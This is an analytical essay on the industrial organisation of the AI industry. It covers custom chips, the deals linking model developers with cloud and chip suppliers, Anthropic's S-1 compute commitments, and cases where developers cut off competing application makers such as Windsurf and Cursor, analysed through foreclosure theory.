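Anthropic is at a much earlier stage, and much of what is known comes from unnamed sources. In April 2026 Reuters reported that the company was considering its own chips but had no team for them. In August a spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic was building a team and would design hardware and models together, according to The Next Web. The company also said that chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD would remain central to its plans. It advertised for engineers who had already brought a chip to production.

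Anthropic has not confirmed who would manufacture the chip. Liu reported in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* that early work had begun and that Anthropic and Samsung had talked. Samsung can make both advanced processors and the memory used alongside them, and Huxiu reports that Anthropic was evaluating Samsung's most advanced manufacturing process. Such talks often end without a deal. Samsung's discussions with OpenAI about a custom chip had stalled by June, according to the same article.

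Reuters reporters Cherney and Hu reported in August that Anthropic had discussed buying MatX, a chip start-up founded by former TPU engineers, for about $7 billion, citing two people briefed on the matter. A third person said the talks had shifted to a partnership. Anthropic declined to comment, and the reporters could not find out why the purchase did not go ahead. They also wrote that the interest in MatX might mean Anthropic wants a training chip, which would be more ambitious than Jalapeño.

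At that price, Anthropic would have had to recover $7 billion on top of the $500 million design cost in the earlier calculation. To do so, it would need to replace 500,000 merchant chips, saving $15,000 on each. That is possible for a company that was already using a million Trainium2 chips in 2025. If it could replace a million merchant chips a year, having its own chip six months earlier would be worth $7.5 billion. But an acquisition would not guarantee that the chip arrived six months earlier, and MatX's engineers could still resign.

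Anthropic recruited Clive Chan, who had worked on Jalapeño, in June 2026, and Amir Salek, a veteran of Google's chip business, in August. Parekh, citing a report in The Information, writes that Anthropic has told investors its small team already uses Claude for design work and finishes faster than its engineers would expect at a company such as Nvidia. Claude got the best score on a recent chip-design test, but that score was only 16.6%, so engineers still have much of the work to do. If the design began in the summer of 2026 and took the usual 18 to 24 months, Anthropic would not have its own chip in large numbers until 2028.

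### Why Google sells TPUs to its rivals

Google at first used the TPU only internally, then began renting it to cloud customers in 2018. Smaller cloud companies later installed TPUs in their own data centres. In October 2026 Oracle announced that it would offer both versions of the eighth-generation TPU from 2027, making it the first large cloud company other than Google to do so. The same week, The Information reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs, on terms that are not public. Parekh notes that OpenAI had also advertised for an engineer to lead the adaptation of its most advanced models to TPUs, for both training and inference. OpenAI had rented some TPUs in 2025 but said then that it had no plans to use them widely.

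Google has little to gain by refusing to sell TPUs to Gemini's main competitors. If the TPU makes Gemini cheaper to run, selling it gives that advantage away, but withholding it would be effective only if those competitors had nothing else to buy. OpenAI can get accelerators from Nvidia and AMD, so a refusal would mostly send its money to those two companies.

Suppose a TPU costs Google $15,000, does as much work as a $40,000 GPU, and sells to a rival AI company for $30,000. Google earns $15,000 on each chip and the rival saves $10,000. Google is better off unless the rival's lower costs reduce the profit on Google's own products by more than $15,000 per chip. Selling is less attractive in a shortage, because Gemini cannot use a TPU sold to OpenAI, and Google also has to count the business it loses by having fewer chips.

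Spreading the cost of design over more chips gives Google only a modest reason to sell TPUs to outside customers. Patel expects Google to make more than ten million TPUs a year within about two years. If Google used only half of them itself, a $500 million design would cost it just $100 per chip. Outside customers help Google more in other ways. Their orders give it more bargaining power with TSMC and the memory makers. They also write software for TPUs and adapt their models to them, which would weaken the advantage that GPUs get from open-weight models. Selling TPUs to competitors also lets Google earn money if one of their models turns out to be better than Gemini. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that sales of TPU systems contributed meaningfully to its cloud revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no separate figure.

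Google still has some benefits from integration. It gets TPUs at cost while its competitors pay a markup, and Gemini's developers learn about the next chip's design long before outsiders do. Google's chip designers also get early access to new Gemini models, which they use to design and debug the hardware. But Google no longer has exclusive use of TPUs. Its lead now depends on lower chip costs and a head start of perhaps a generation, and a rival with a better model could overcome both advantages.

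Selling TPUs to other companies may also limit co-design. Google can fit a chip's dimensions to Gemini if the chip serves only Gemini, but Oracle's customers will bring models of many shapes. If Patel is right about OpenAI's models, they would suit a TPU with smaller matrix units, while Google's models might not. IBM faced a similar conflict when its PC and mainframe customers wanted different things. OpenAI's decision to buy TPUs suggests either that the mismatch is smaller than Patel thinks or that OpenAI needs computing capacity badly enough to accept chips that do not fit its models very well.

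The purchase makes OpenAI depend on a direct competitor for part of its chip supply. Google could give OpenAI later deliveries or older chips than Gemini gets, and a contract could not easily cover every such case. OpenAI is protected because it also uses chips from Nvidia and AMD and will soon have its own chip, Jalapeño. Jalapeño is therefore useful even for work that stays on TPUs, because Google has to offer terms good enough to keep OpenAI from moving that work elsewhere.

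## Model developers and the companies that supply their computing, 2019 to 2026

Model developers need far more computing than their early customers can pay for, and the largest cloud and chip companies have both equipment and money. Since 2019 the two groups have tied their businesses together through contracts that combine investments with promises to buy. OpenAI's contract required it to use only Microsoft's cloud until January 2025, but in 2026 it could order computing from Google, Oracle, Amazon and others. Each side risks hold-up, in which the other demands better terms once switching is difficult, because the developer adapts its models to a supplier's chips and the supplier builds data centres for the developer.

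### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and in 2019 it created a company that could accept investors' money. That July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. OpenAI chose Microsoft's Azure as its only cloud and Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling its technology. Microsoft built supercomputers to OpenAI's requirements and got early access to the models OpenAI trained on them. In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Microsoft made a further investment that press reports put at $10 billion.

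OpenAI also paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, 20% according to press reports. A revenue share reduces sales much less than a markup on every unit does. In the earlier example of double marginalization, an integrated company sold 40 units, and a separate supplier's markup cut sales to 20. If the supplier instead sells at cost and takes 20% of revenue, the developer earns 0.8 × (100 − Q) × Q − 20 × Q. It earns the most by selling 37.5 units, so customers lose very little.

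Microsoft's lack of control over OpenAI was a bigger problem. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board and heard about the decision only shortly before the public did. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. In *AI Integration and Modularization* (Stratechery, 2024), Ben Thompson concluded that building a strategy around a partner one does not control is extremely risky. In Grossman and Hart's terms, Microsoft had contracts for cloud services and licences, but OpenAI's board held the residual rights of control. Microsoft soon hired most of the staff of another model developer, Inflection, and put more effort into offering other companies' models.

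The two companies then loosened their agreement in stages.

| Date | OpenAI's choice of cloud | What Microsoft received or kept |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Azure only | Preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology |
| January 2025 | Other clouds, if Microsoft declined to supply new capacity itself | The right to supply new capacity before anyone else |
| October 2025 | Any cloud for new capacity; sales of model access to developers stayed on Azure | A $250 billion order for Azure and a stake of about 27% |
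| April 2026 | Any cloud for all products | A non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and a capped share of revenue until 2030 |

OpenAI wanted capacity faster than Microsoft was willing to build it, so exclusivity had become a constraint on OpenAI. Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for a fixed order, which is easier to plan for than the right to supply whatever OpenAI turns out to need. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of computing contracts for OpenAI. Azure has about a third of that total, and Oracle has more, at roughly $300 billion. The total includes contracts at face value, even those that set only an upper limit, and OpenAI has disclosed few of the terms on which it could cancel them.

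### Amazon, Google and Nvidia

Anthropic has never had an exclusive supplier of computing. Google and Amazon both invested in it in 2023, and it has rented computing from both since. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon lent Anthropic $8.0 billion between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which can turn into shares.

Amazon and Google attached different conditions to their newer investments in Anthropic. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of shares under an April 2026 agreement and promised up to $15 billion more, available in steps of $5 billion as contracted computing capacity reaches agreed milestones. Google bought about $10.0 billion of shares under a March agreement and promised up to $20 billion more, partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue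 targets. Amazon's money therefore arrives as Anthropic's bills grow, but Google can delay its payments when sales disappoint and Anthropic would need the money most.

When Anthropic's older notes fall due, Amazon can also collect by withholding some of the payments it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements, instead of waiting for cash. An ordinary lender lacks this option. Amazon still held $6.2 billion of the notes in 2026.

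Neither Amazon nor Google controls Anthropic. Google has agreed to limit its stake to 14.99%, and Amazon has a limit of 12%, though each can waive its own limit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners hold most of a class of shares that has almost no voting rights, while a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If Anthropic's managers want to buy from another cloud provider, Amazon and Google cannot outvote them.

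In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Jensen Huang had estimated that Nvidia sells about $35 billion of equipment for each gigawatt, so the investment would have covered less than a third of OpenAI's purchases. The companies never signed a final contract on those terms, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares instead.

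### How an investment comes back as a sale

Critics call such deals circular because the supplier's money can return to it. In the April deal, Amazon paid about $5 billion for shares and Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Anthropic pays as it uses Amazon's computers, and Amazon records the payments as cloud revenue. If the first $5 billion of payments comes out of Amazon's investment, Amazon gets its cash back, keeps the shares and reports $5 billion more in sales. It still has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity.

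If Anthropic grows, Amazon can also raise the value of its Anthropic holding in its accounts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Adding it Up* that Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and shares at $238.7 billion on 30 September 2026. Such estimates are uncertain. Amazon valued the notes alone at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic, which owes them, valued the same notes at $130.5 billion on the same day.

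Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic can fund only part of what Anthropic must spend with them. Amazon's $5 billion and the further $15 billion would cover 18% of Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon, and Google's $30 billion would cover about 25% of the minimum Anthropic owes Google. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

Broadcom's arrangement is more circular. Anthropic leases equipment from Broadcom and can pay the quarterly rent with notes instead of cash, up to a total of $42 billion. Rijo reports that the agreement forbids Broadcom to pay out any of this money in cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter. A billion dollars of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion, or to $1.90 billion at the 13% rate that applies to notes issued during what the agreement calls a breach period.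 Broadcom can report income from the lease if it considers payment likely, but it receives no cash for rent paid in notes until Anthropic repays them.

In the late 1990s Lucent and Nortel lent telephone companies billions of dollars to buy their equipment. Many of those customers went bankrupt, and sales that had looked healthy became bad debts. Anthropic has much more revenue than most of those borrowers had, which makes the comparison less alarming. But some of that revenue comes from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which buy its models while also funding it and supplying its computing.

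### Revenue and computing costs in Anthropic's accounts

In the United States, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must publish its accounts and main risks in a document called an S-1. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice in the following weeks. Its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

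Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

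Press figures for Anthropic's computing costs differ because they cover different periods and uses. Forlini reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter alone. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives $8.9 billion for the whole first half. Zinner's statement that computing took 55% of first-half revenue implies nearly the same amount. Less than a third of the $8.9 billion was spent on serving customers, and most of it went to research and development. Customers therefore paid more than five times the cost of the computing used for their requests.

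By these figures, Anthropic spent about 70 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter and 48 cents in the second. The amount rose to 58 cents in the third, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Revenue can grow quickly without extra cost while Anthropic has unused capacity under its long-term contracts, but once that capacity runs out, the company has to pay the higher short-term price for more.

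Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half has little to do with computing. Anthropic has to record Amazon's convertible notes as a debt at their current value, so the debt grows when investors value Anthropic more highly, which adds to the loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the same six months and $131 billion on hand.

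### What the totals of $542 billion to $900 billion count

The October S-1 described individual commitments but left the total blank, so journalists made their own sums.

| Amount | What it includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Sean |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for later capacity | Forlini |
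| $671.5 billion | Signed contracts at face value, including upper limits | AIStockWire |
| About $800 billion | Commitments in the October filing | Mowshowitz, Downing |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, in the amendment of 2 November | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same, in the amendment of 10 November | EconoTimes |

Forlini lists two large items separately from her total: $125.2 billion of lease payments for Anthropic's planned data centres and up to $120.5 billion for computing from SpaceX. Adding both gives between $788 billion and $813 billion, which probably explains most of the gap between $542 billion and $800 billion. The sum would be too high if the $417 billion already included part of the SpaceX agreements.

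Forlini's total also includes the $125–150 billion that Anthropic leaves out of its own. This is an estimate for TPU capacity that suppliers should deliver between 2028 and 2031, and the price depends on how much they deliver. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that estimated payments outside the official total had risen to $150–175 billion by November. If this is an updated figure for the same capacity, adding it to the official total gives more than $1 trillion.

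The official total of $895.4 billion is the best measure of how much Anthropic has agreed to buy, but the company would not owe all of it in every circumstance. About $213.8 billion depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding a loan or a building, or belongs to agreements that a party can end. The payments are also spread over many years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in $67.8 billion in a year, which is less than it owes for those 12 months, so it has to keep growing to pay for the computing it has ordered.

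### Suppliers that also compete

Anthropic acknowledges in its S-1 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its competitors. They could serve their own AI products first when computing capacity is short. They also learn how much computing Anthropic needs and how it runs its business, which could help them compete.

Anthropic's main protection is multi-homing, or using several competing suppliers at once. It has written software, which it calls an orchestration layer, that can assign each piece of work to Trainium, TPUs, or Nvidia or AMD GPUs in several companies' data centres. Anthropic says the software took years of heavy investment, and a smaller developer could hardly justify the cost. The software lets Anthropic move work to the cheapest suitable chip and makes any threat to leave a supplier more believable.

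Anthropic also plans to depend less on the cloud companies through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land and power, provide the buildings and run the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment inside. Much as Coase would have expected, it intends to reserve space and electricity early and choose the accelerators later, once it knows more about its needs.

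Anthropic Direct involves very little ownership. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Some of its power agreements last 20 years, while its chip leases last about five. Anthropic can therefore change chips several times at the same site, but it has to keep finding customers for as long as it pays for the electricity. It will still depend on the companies that design the chips, including Google.

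### Whether contracts prevent hold-up

If Klein and his co-authors are right, contracts should be longest and hardest to leave where an investment is worth least to anyone else. Few companies other than Amazon and Anthropic use Trainium in large numbers, while almost any developer can use Nvidia's GPUs. The contract terms Zinner describes only partly fit this prediction.

| Supplier | Main chips | Anthropic's commitment | End date | Ways out |
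|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Serious breach by Google |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Serious breach by Microsoft; capacity it never delivers |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side, with 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

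Amazon has the most specialised chips and the longest contract, while SpaceX has ordinary GPUs and the loosest terms. Microsoft is an exception to this pattern, because it rents out the same kind of GPUs as SpaceX but obtained a binding minimum for about seven years. It probably wanted protection against a general fall in demand for AI, which would reduce the value of all accelerators, even those that many companies could use.

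SpaceX became a supplier to Anthropic through a series of agreements between May and October 2026. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how Anthropic rushed to find computing capacity after unexpected demand for Claude Code. SpaceX develops Grok, a competitor to Claude, but it already had data centres full of Nvidia's chips. Anthropic's payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered all the agreed capacity.

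SpaceX can give notice on the first agreement in January 2027 and on the second in March, and Anthropic could lose all of the capacity by the end of May. Cape Fear Advisors note that Anthropic expects to make only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable payments by September 2027, so much of the capacity that might replace SpaceX's will come later. While chips are scarce, SpaceX could threaten to give notice unless Anthropic pays more, or it could keep the machines for Grok. Software that runs Claude on four kinds of chip would help Anthropic only if another supplier had spare capacity.

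SpaceX also depends on Anthropic. In the third quarter, one unnamed customer provided $5.0 billion, or 34.5%, of SpaceX's revenue, and Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic. If chips became plentiful, SpaceX would struggle to replace Anthropic, which could then demand a discount.

Long contracts protect Anthropic from sudden price increases and give its suppliers a reason to build capacity, but Anthropic takes the risk that its own customers will buy less than it expects. Short-term computing costs more partly because it lets the buyer avoid that risk. Contracts do not prevent every form of hold-up, because a court would find it hard to decide, for example, whether Amazon had given its own engineers the better machines. Outsiders cannot tell whether any supplier has engaged in hold-up, because Anthropic blacked out many prices and conditions in the contracts it published.

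### Who loses if demand falls

Kahn points out that most of Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Anthropic uses most of its computing for research and could stop much of that work, but it would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments.

If Anthropic had more computing capacity than it needed, SpaceX would probably lose revenue first, because Anthropic could give notice in early 2027 and stop paying 90 days later. If Anthropic still had too much capacity after that, its shareholders, including Amazon and Google, would lose next. A 50% fall in Anthropic's value would reduce the value of Amazon's stake by about $119 billion. That is more than the minimum Anthropic has agreed to spend with Amazon over ten years, although Amazon paid far less than $119 billion for the stake.

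If Anthropic ran out of money, its suppliers would have a right to payment but might not get it. The largest could survive the loss. By the newsletter's calculation, Anthropic's average yearly commitment to each supplier equals 1.5% of revenue at Amazon, 2.1% at Microsoft and 4.1% at Alphabet. It is 39% at Broadcom and the internet company Akamai, and about 23 times current revenue at Nscale, a young data-centre company. A company like Nscale has to borrow to build, so its lenders could also lose money.

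Some of the loans are less directly tied to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of about $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June 2026. A separate company would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would compensate some of the lenders if the used chips were worth less than expected. Broadcom and investors who own no shares in any AI company could therefore lose money if demand for Claude fell.

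Smaller suppliers that cannot borrow could also fail before demand falls. A $34.9 billion part of Anthropic's agreement with Lambda, another data-centre company, ends if Lambda does not secure its building. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. He competes with those companies, so he has a reason to exaggerate, but in November Anthropic added a warning to its S-1 that suppliers without financing might deliver late, charge more or deliver nothing.

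Anthropic has some room for error. Its $131 billion would cover almost two years of payments at the rate due in the first 12 months, even before the share sale. In December 2025, before Anthropic made most of its present commitments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company plans for a rate of growth that it expects to exceed nine times out of ten. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year, 1.7 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

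### Stratechery's map, two and a half years later

In a 2024 article, Thompson classified the large cloud companies by how closely they joined chips, models and applications. In this classification, Google was integrated, Amazon was modular, and Microsoft was somewhere in between because of its partnership with OpenAI.

| Company | Stratechery's description in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
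| Google | Joins its own chips, cloud, models and applications; offers TPUs only in its own cloud | Still owns all of these, but sells TPUs to other companies and is a major supplier to Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Relies on OpenAI's models; most work runs on Nvidia's chips | Has a large stake in OpenAI but no exclusive rights; also sells Claude and trains its own models |
| Amazon | Lets customers choose among many models; treats models as interchangeable | Still offers many models, but has invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both agreed to use Trainium |

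Microsoft has moved towards Amazon's position, as Thompson expected after the crisis at OpenAI. Amazon has changed in a way his map did not cover. It still has no leading model of its own, but Anthropic's engineers help design its Trainium chips and train Claude on them. Thompson doubted that a cloud company's own chips would threaten Nvidia unless that cloud company also integrated everything else, as Google had. Amazon found another way, by combining its chip programme with a long contract with Anthropic and a minority stake in the company. Such a partnership does not guarantee a successful chip, since Microsoft has made slower progress with Maia despite its close ties to OpenAI.

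Thompson also predicted that customers would treat models as commodities, so companies would gain more from selling one layer to as many customers as possible than from combining layers. But commodity sellers rarely collect five times their direct computing costs, as Anthropic did in early 2026, and a chip shortage can explain only part of that. He was more accurate about the value of reaching many customers. Anthropic sells Claude through all three of the largest clouds, OpenAI negotiated for years for the right to do the same, and Google now earns money from competitors' models as well as from Gemini.

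## Model developers and application makers in each other's markets, 2020 to 2026

Anthropic buys computing from companies that compete with it. Many of its own customers also buy from a competitor, because they build applications on Claude and Anthropic sells applications too. Developing models and making applications were separate businesses at first. When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, it had no application for the public, and its customers made nearly every product that used the model.

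### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI sold GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sent text to OpenAI's servers and received the model's continuation, and OpenAI charged by the token. By March 2021 more than 300 applications used the API, including AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Another early customer was Jasper, whose software wrote advertisements and blog posts.

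GPT-3 continued whatever text it received and often failed to follow plain requests. To get a slogan, an application had to send text that a slogan would naturally follow, such as a product description and several finished examples. Writing such prompts was a large part of what early application companies offered. OpenAI then trained its models to follow instructions, which made much of this work unnecessary.

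Investors valued Jasper at $1.5 billion in October 2022. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was free and could write an advertisement from a one-line request. Jasper cut jobs the following summer and focused on tools for marketing departments. ChatGPT had made OpenAI an application company. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026 and brought in about two-thirds of OpenAI's revenue.

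OpenAI kept supplying its API customers, and in March 2023 it offered them the model behind ChatGPT at a tenth of the price of its best earlier model. Jasper could now buy a better model for less, but so could any new competitor, and Jasper's customers could go directly to OpenAI. An application company can lose its business this way even if its supplier treats it fairly.

### Claude Code, Codex and Windsurf

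Programming became the most valuable use of models outside chat. In 2021, Microsoft's GitHub introduced Copilot, which used OpenAI's Codex model to suggest a programmer's next few lines. Anysphere's Cursor and its rival Windsurf were complete code editors that let users choose among models from several developers.

In 2025 the model suppliers entered the market for AI programming tools themselves. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February and released it fully in May. OpenAI introduced its own coding agent that spring and reused the name Codex. These agents read a project, edit its files, run the tests and try again if the tests fail. Programmers call the software that gives a model its tools and instructions a harness. A developer that owns both the model and the harness can train the model on tasks inside that harness, which is co-design one layer further up than the chip. According to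 Besanson, Claude Code had reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue and 54% of the market for AI programming tools by February 2026.

Windsurf was the first customer to lose a supplier over such competition. In spring 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In June Anthropic cut Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, according to the website The State of AI. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for long-term customers.

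OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its engineers, and Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. Anthropic then restored Windsurf's direct access to its models. Devin also competes with Claude Code, so Anthropic had evidently objected to OpenAI owning Windsurf, not to supplying a competitor.

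### Cursor's costs and its own models

Cursor charged most individual users a monthly fee, typically $20, and paid model developers by the token. An agent that works through a whole project uses far more tokens than a tool that completes a line of code. In June 2025 Cursor replaced its monthly allowance of 500 fast requests with $20 worth of model use at the developers' list prices. Some users ran up unexpected charges, and in July the company apologised and offered refunds.

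At Anthropic's average margin in the first half of 2026, $20 of use at list prices costs the company less than $4 in computing. It can therefore give a Claude Code subscriber several times that much use for $20 and still cover the computing cost. Cursor buys Claude from Anthropic and would lose money if it used Claude to match that offer. Economists call it a price squeeze when an integrated supplier's retail price leaves too little margin for competitors that buy from it.

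The comparison somewhat exaggerates Anthropic's advantage. Large customers negotiate discounts, and when chips are scarce, Anthropic gives up API sales for every chip it uses on Claude Code. Its real cost is then much closer to the API price. But the squeeze gave Cursor a good reason to look for a cheaper model, and training one from scratch would have been very expensive.

In October 2025 Cursor released Composer, a model trained to work inside its editor. It released Composer 2 in March 2026, and users discovered from a label in the software that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor confirmed this and said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest.

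When Cursor uses Composer, it pays for computing but not for another developer's markup. If running Composer cost a fifth as much as buying Claude, Cursor could cut its model bill by 40% by moving half of its work to Composer. Composer also made Cursor a model developer, though a small one, so by 2026 application makers had moved into models as well as model developers into applications.

### SpaceX buys Cursor's maker

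In April 2026 SpaceX announced that it had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). In June, days after its stock-market listing, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, as CBS News reported in *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion*. The price was about 23 times Cursor's annual revenue, which was then about $2.6 billion, according to Barchart's *SpaceX to acquire AI coding startup Cursor in $60 billion deal*.

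The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing cited by Verdict. Cursor (2026) confirmed it the same day and said the main benefit was access to SpaceX's GPUs, which would let it train stronger models that cost less to run. The two companies had already released a jointly developed model, Grok 4.5, in July, and Grok 4.6 two days before the purchase closed. They therefore began designing the model and the application together before they had a common owner, although both already expected the merger to go ahead.

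Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end its contract with Cursor and would not supply it with future models, including its next one, Astra. It proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract after Elon Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

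Musk and Sam Altman also had a personal dispute, and had been in court earlier in the year over Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor* (2026). It is therefore hard to tell how much contracts, competition and the dispute with Musk each contributed to the decision.

The damage to Cursor was probably small. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models accounted for around 5% of user traffic, according to Brandsit's *OpenAI cuts Cursor off from its models following its acquisition by SpaceX*. Users could also connect their own OpenAI accounts or install OpenAI's Codex extension. However, a personal account does not fully replace the lost access, because some of Cursor's most convenient features need a model that Cursor itself supplies (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*).

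A few hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic instead promised more computing for Claude in Cursor. IDC (2026), a market research firm, suggests that Anthropic may have done this because it values SpaceX's computing. That is plausible, since Anthropic rents a great deal of it and SpaceX can give notice to end the rental from early 2027. Refusing to serve SpaceX's new subsidiary could have hurt Anthropic in any talks about extending the rental.

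The table lists the main cases in which a developer stopped supplying a competitor or a company connected with one.

| Date | Supplier | Customer | Connection with a competing developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Windsurf | OpenAI was expected to buy it |
| Summer 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Is one; Anthropic objected to its use of Claude for benchmarking |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | xAI's engineers, who used Claude through Cursor | Worked for one |
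| August 2026 | OpenAI | Cursor | SpaceX, the owner of xAI, had bought it |

In every case, the customer belonged to another model developer or seemed about to. By contrast, Anthropic kept selling Claude to Cursor for more than a year while Cursor competed directly with Claude Code. An owner that develops models can learn from a competitor's output and steer the application's users towards its own model, so it threatens both the supplier's main business and its application. The list covers only refusals that became public. Suppliers could also give competitors worse service, which would be much harder to detect.

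### Whether a supplier gains by refusing to sell

Lawyers and economists associated with the University of Chicago, including Aaron Director and Robert Bork, doubted that foreclosure is usually profitable. They argued that a monopolist can collect its monopoly profit only once and does not need to own the next layer to do so.

In the earlier example of double marginalization, where the price is 100 − Q and the cost is 20 per unit, a developer that sells to many competing application companies earns the full monopoly profit of 1,600 by charging them 60 per unit. Buying one of them and refusing to supply the others would not increase the developer's profit.

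If the independent companies improve their applications so that every customer would pay 10 more, a developer that keeps supplying them can charge 65, sell 45 units and earn 2,025. Refusing to sell to them would cost it 425. On this view, a monopolist that takes over the next layer probably expects to do the work better, and courts have little reason to object.

Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Steven Salop replied in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (1990) with an economic model in which two competing suppliers sell to two application companies at cost, which is 20. One supplier then buys an application company and stops selling to the other. The remaining supplier now has no competitor for that customer and can raise its price to, say, 35. The independent application becomes more expensive, and some of its users move to the merged company. The merged company can then raise its own price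 too, so it gains from refusing to sell even though it never had a monopoly.

Critics found two weaknesses in this argument. First, the independent application company could merge with the remaining supplier and get its input at cost again. Ordover and his co-authors answered that the first merged company could prevent this by continuing to offer the input at a price just low enough to make a second merger unattractive. Second, once the independent company is paying 35, the merged company would profit by offering to supply it at 34, so its refusal is believable only if something commits it to refuse. A public quarrel like the one between Altman and Musk may be a stronger commitment than a business plan.

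In *A Primer on Foreclosure* (2007), Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole, building on earlier work by Tirole and Oliver Hart, showed that a single supplier may be unable to collect its monopoly profit even once. Suppose it sells to two application companies under secret contracts, and total profit is highest, at 1,600, when each company sells 20 units at 60. After the first company has agreed to pay for its 20 units, the supplier and the second company can earn more together if the second sells 30 units instead of 20. The price falls to 50 and their joint profit rises from 800 to 900, but the first company loses because its units now also sell at 50.

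The first company foresees this and refuses to pay so much. Each company then sells about 27 units at a price of about 47, for a total profit of 1,422. Total profit falls as more application companies enter, reaching 576 with nine. If the supplier owns one of them, extra sales by the others reduce its own earnings, so it has a reason to limit those sales. It can stop supplying the others, raise the price back to 60 and earn 1,600. This leaves the applications' buyers worse off, but it is profitable for the supplier because it restores a monopoly that competition among application companies had weakened.

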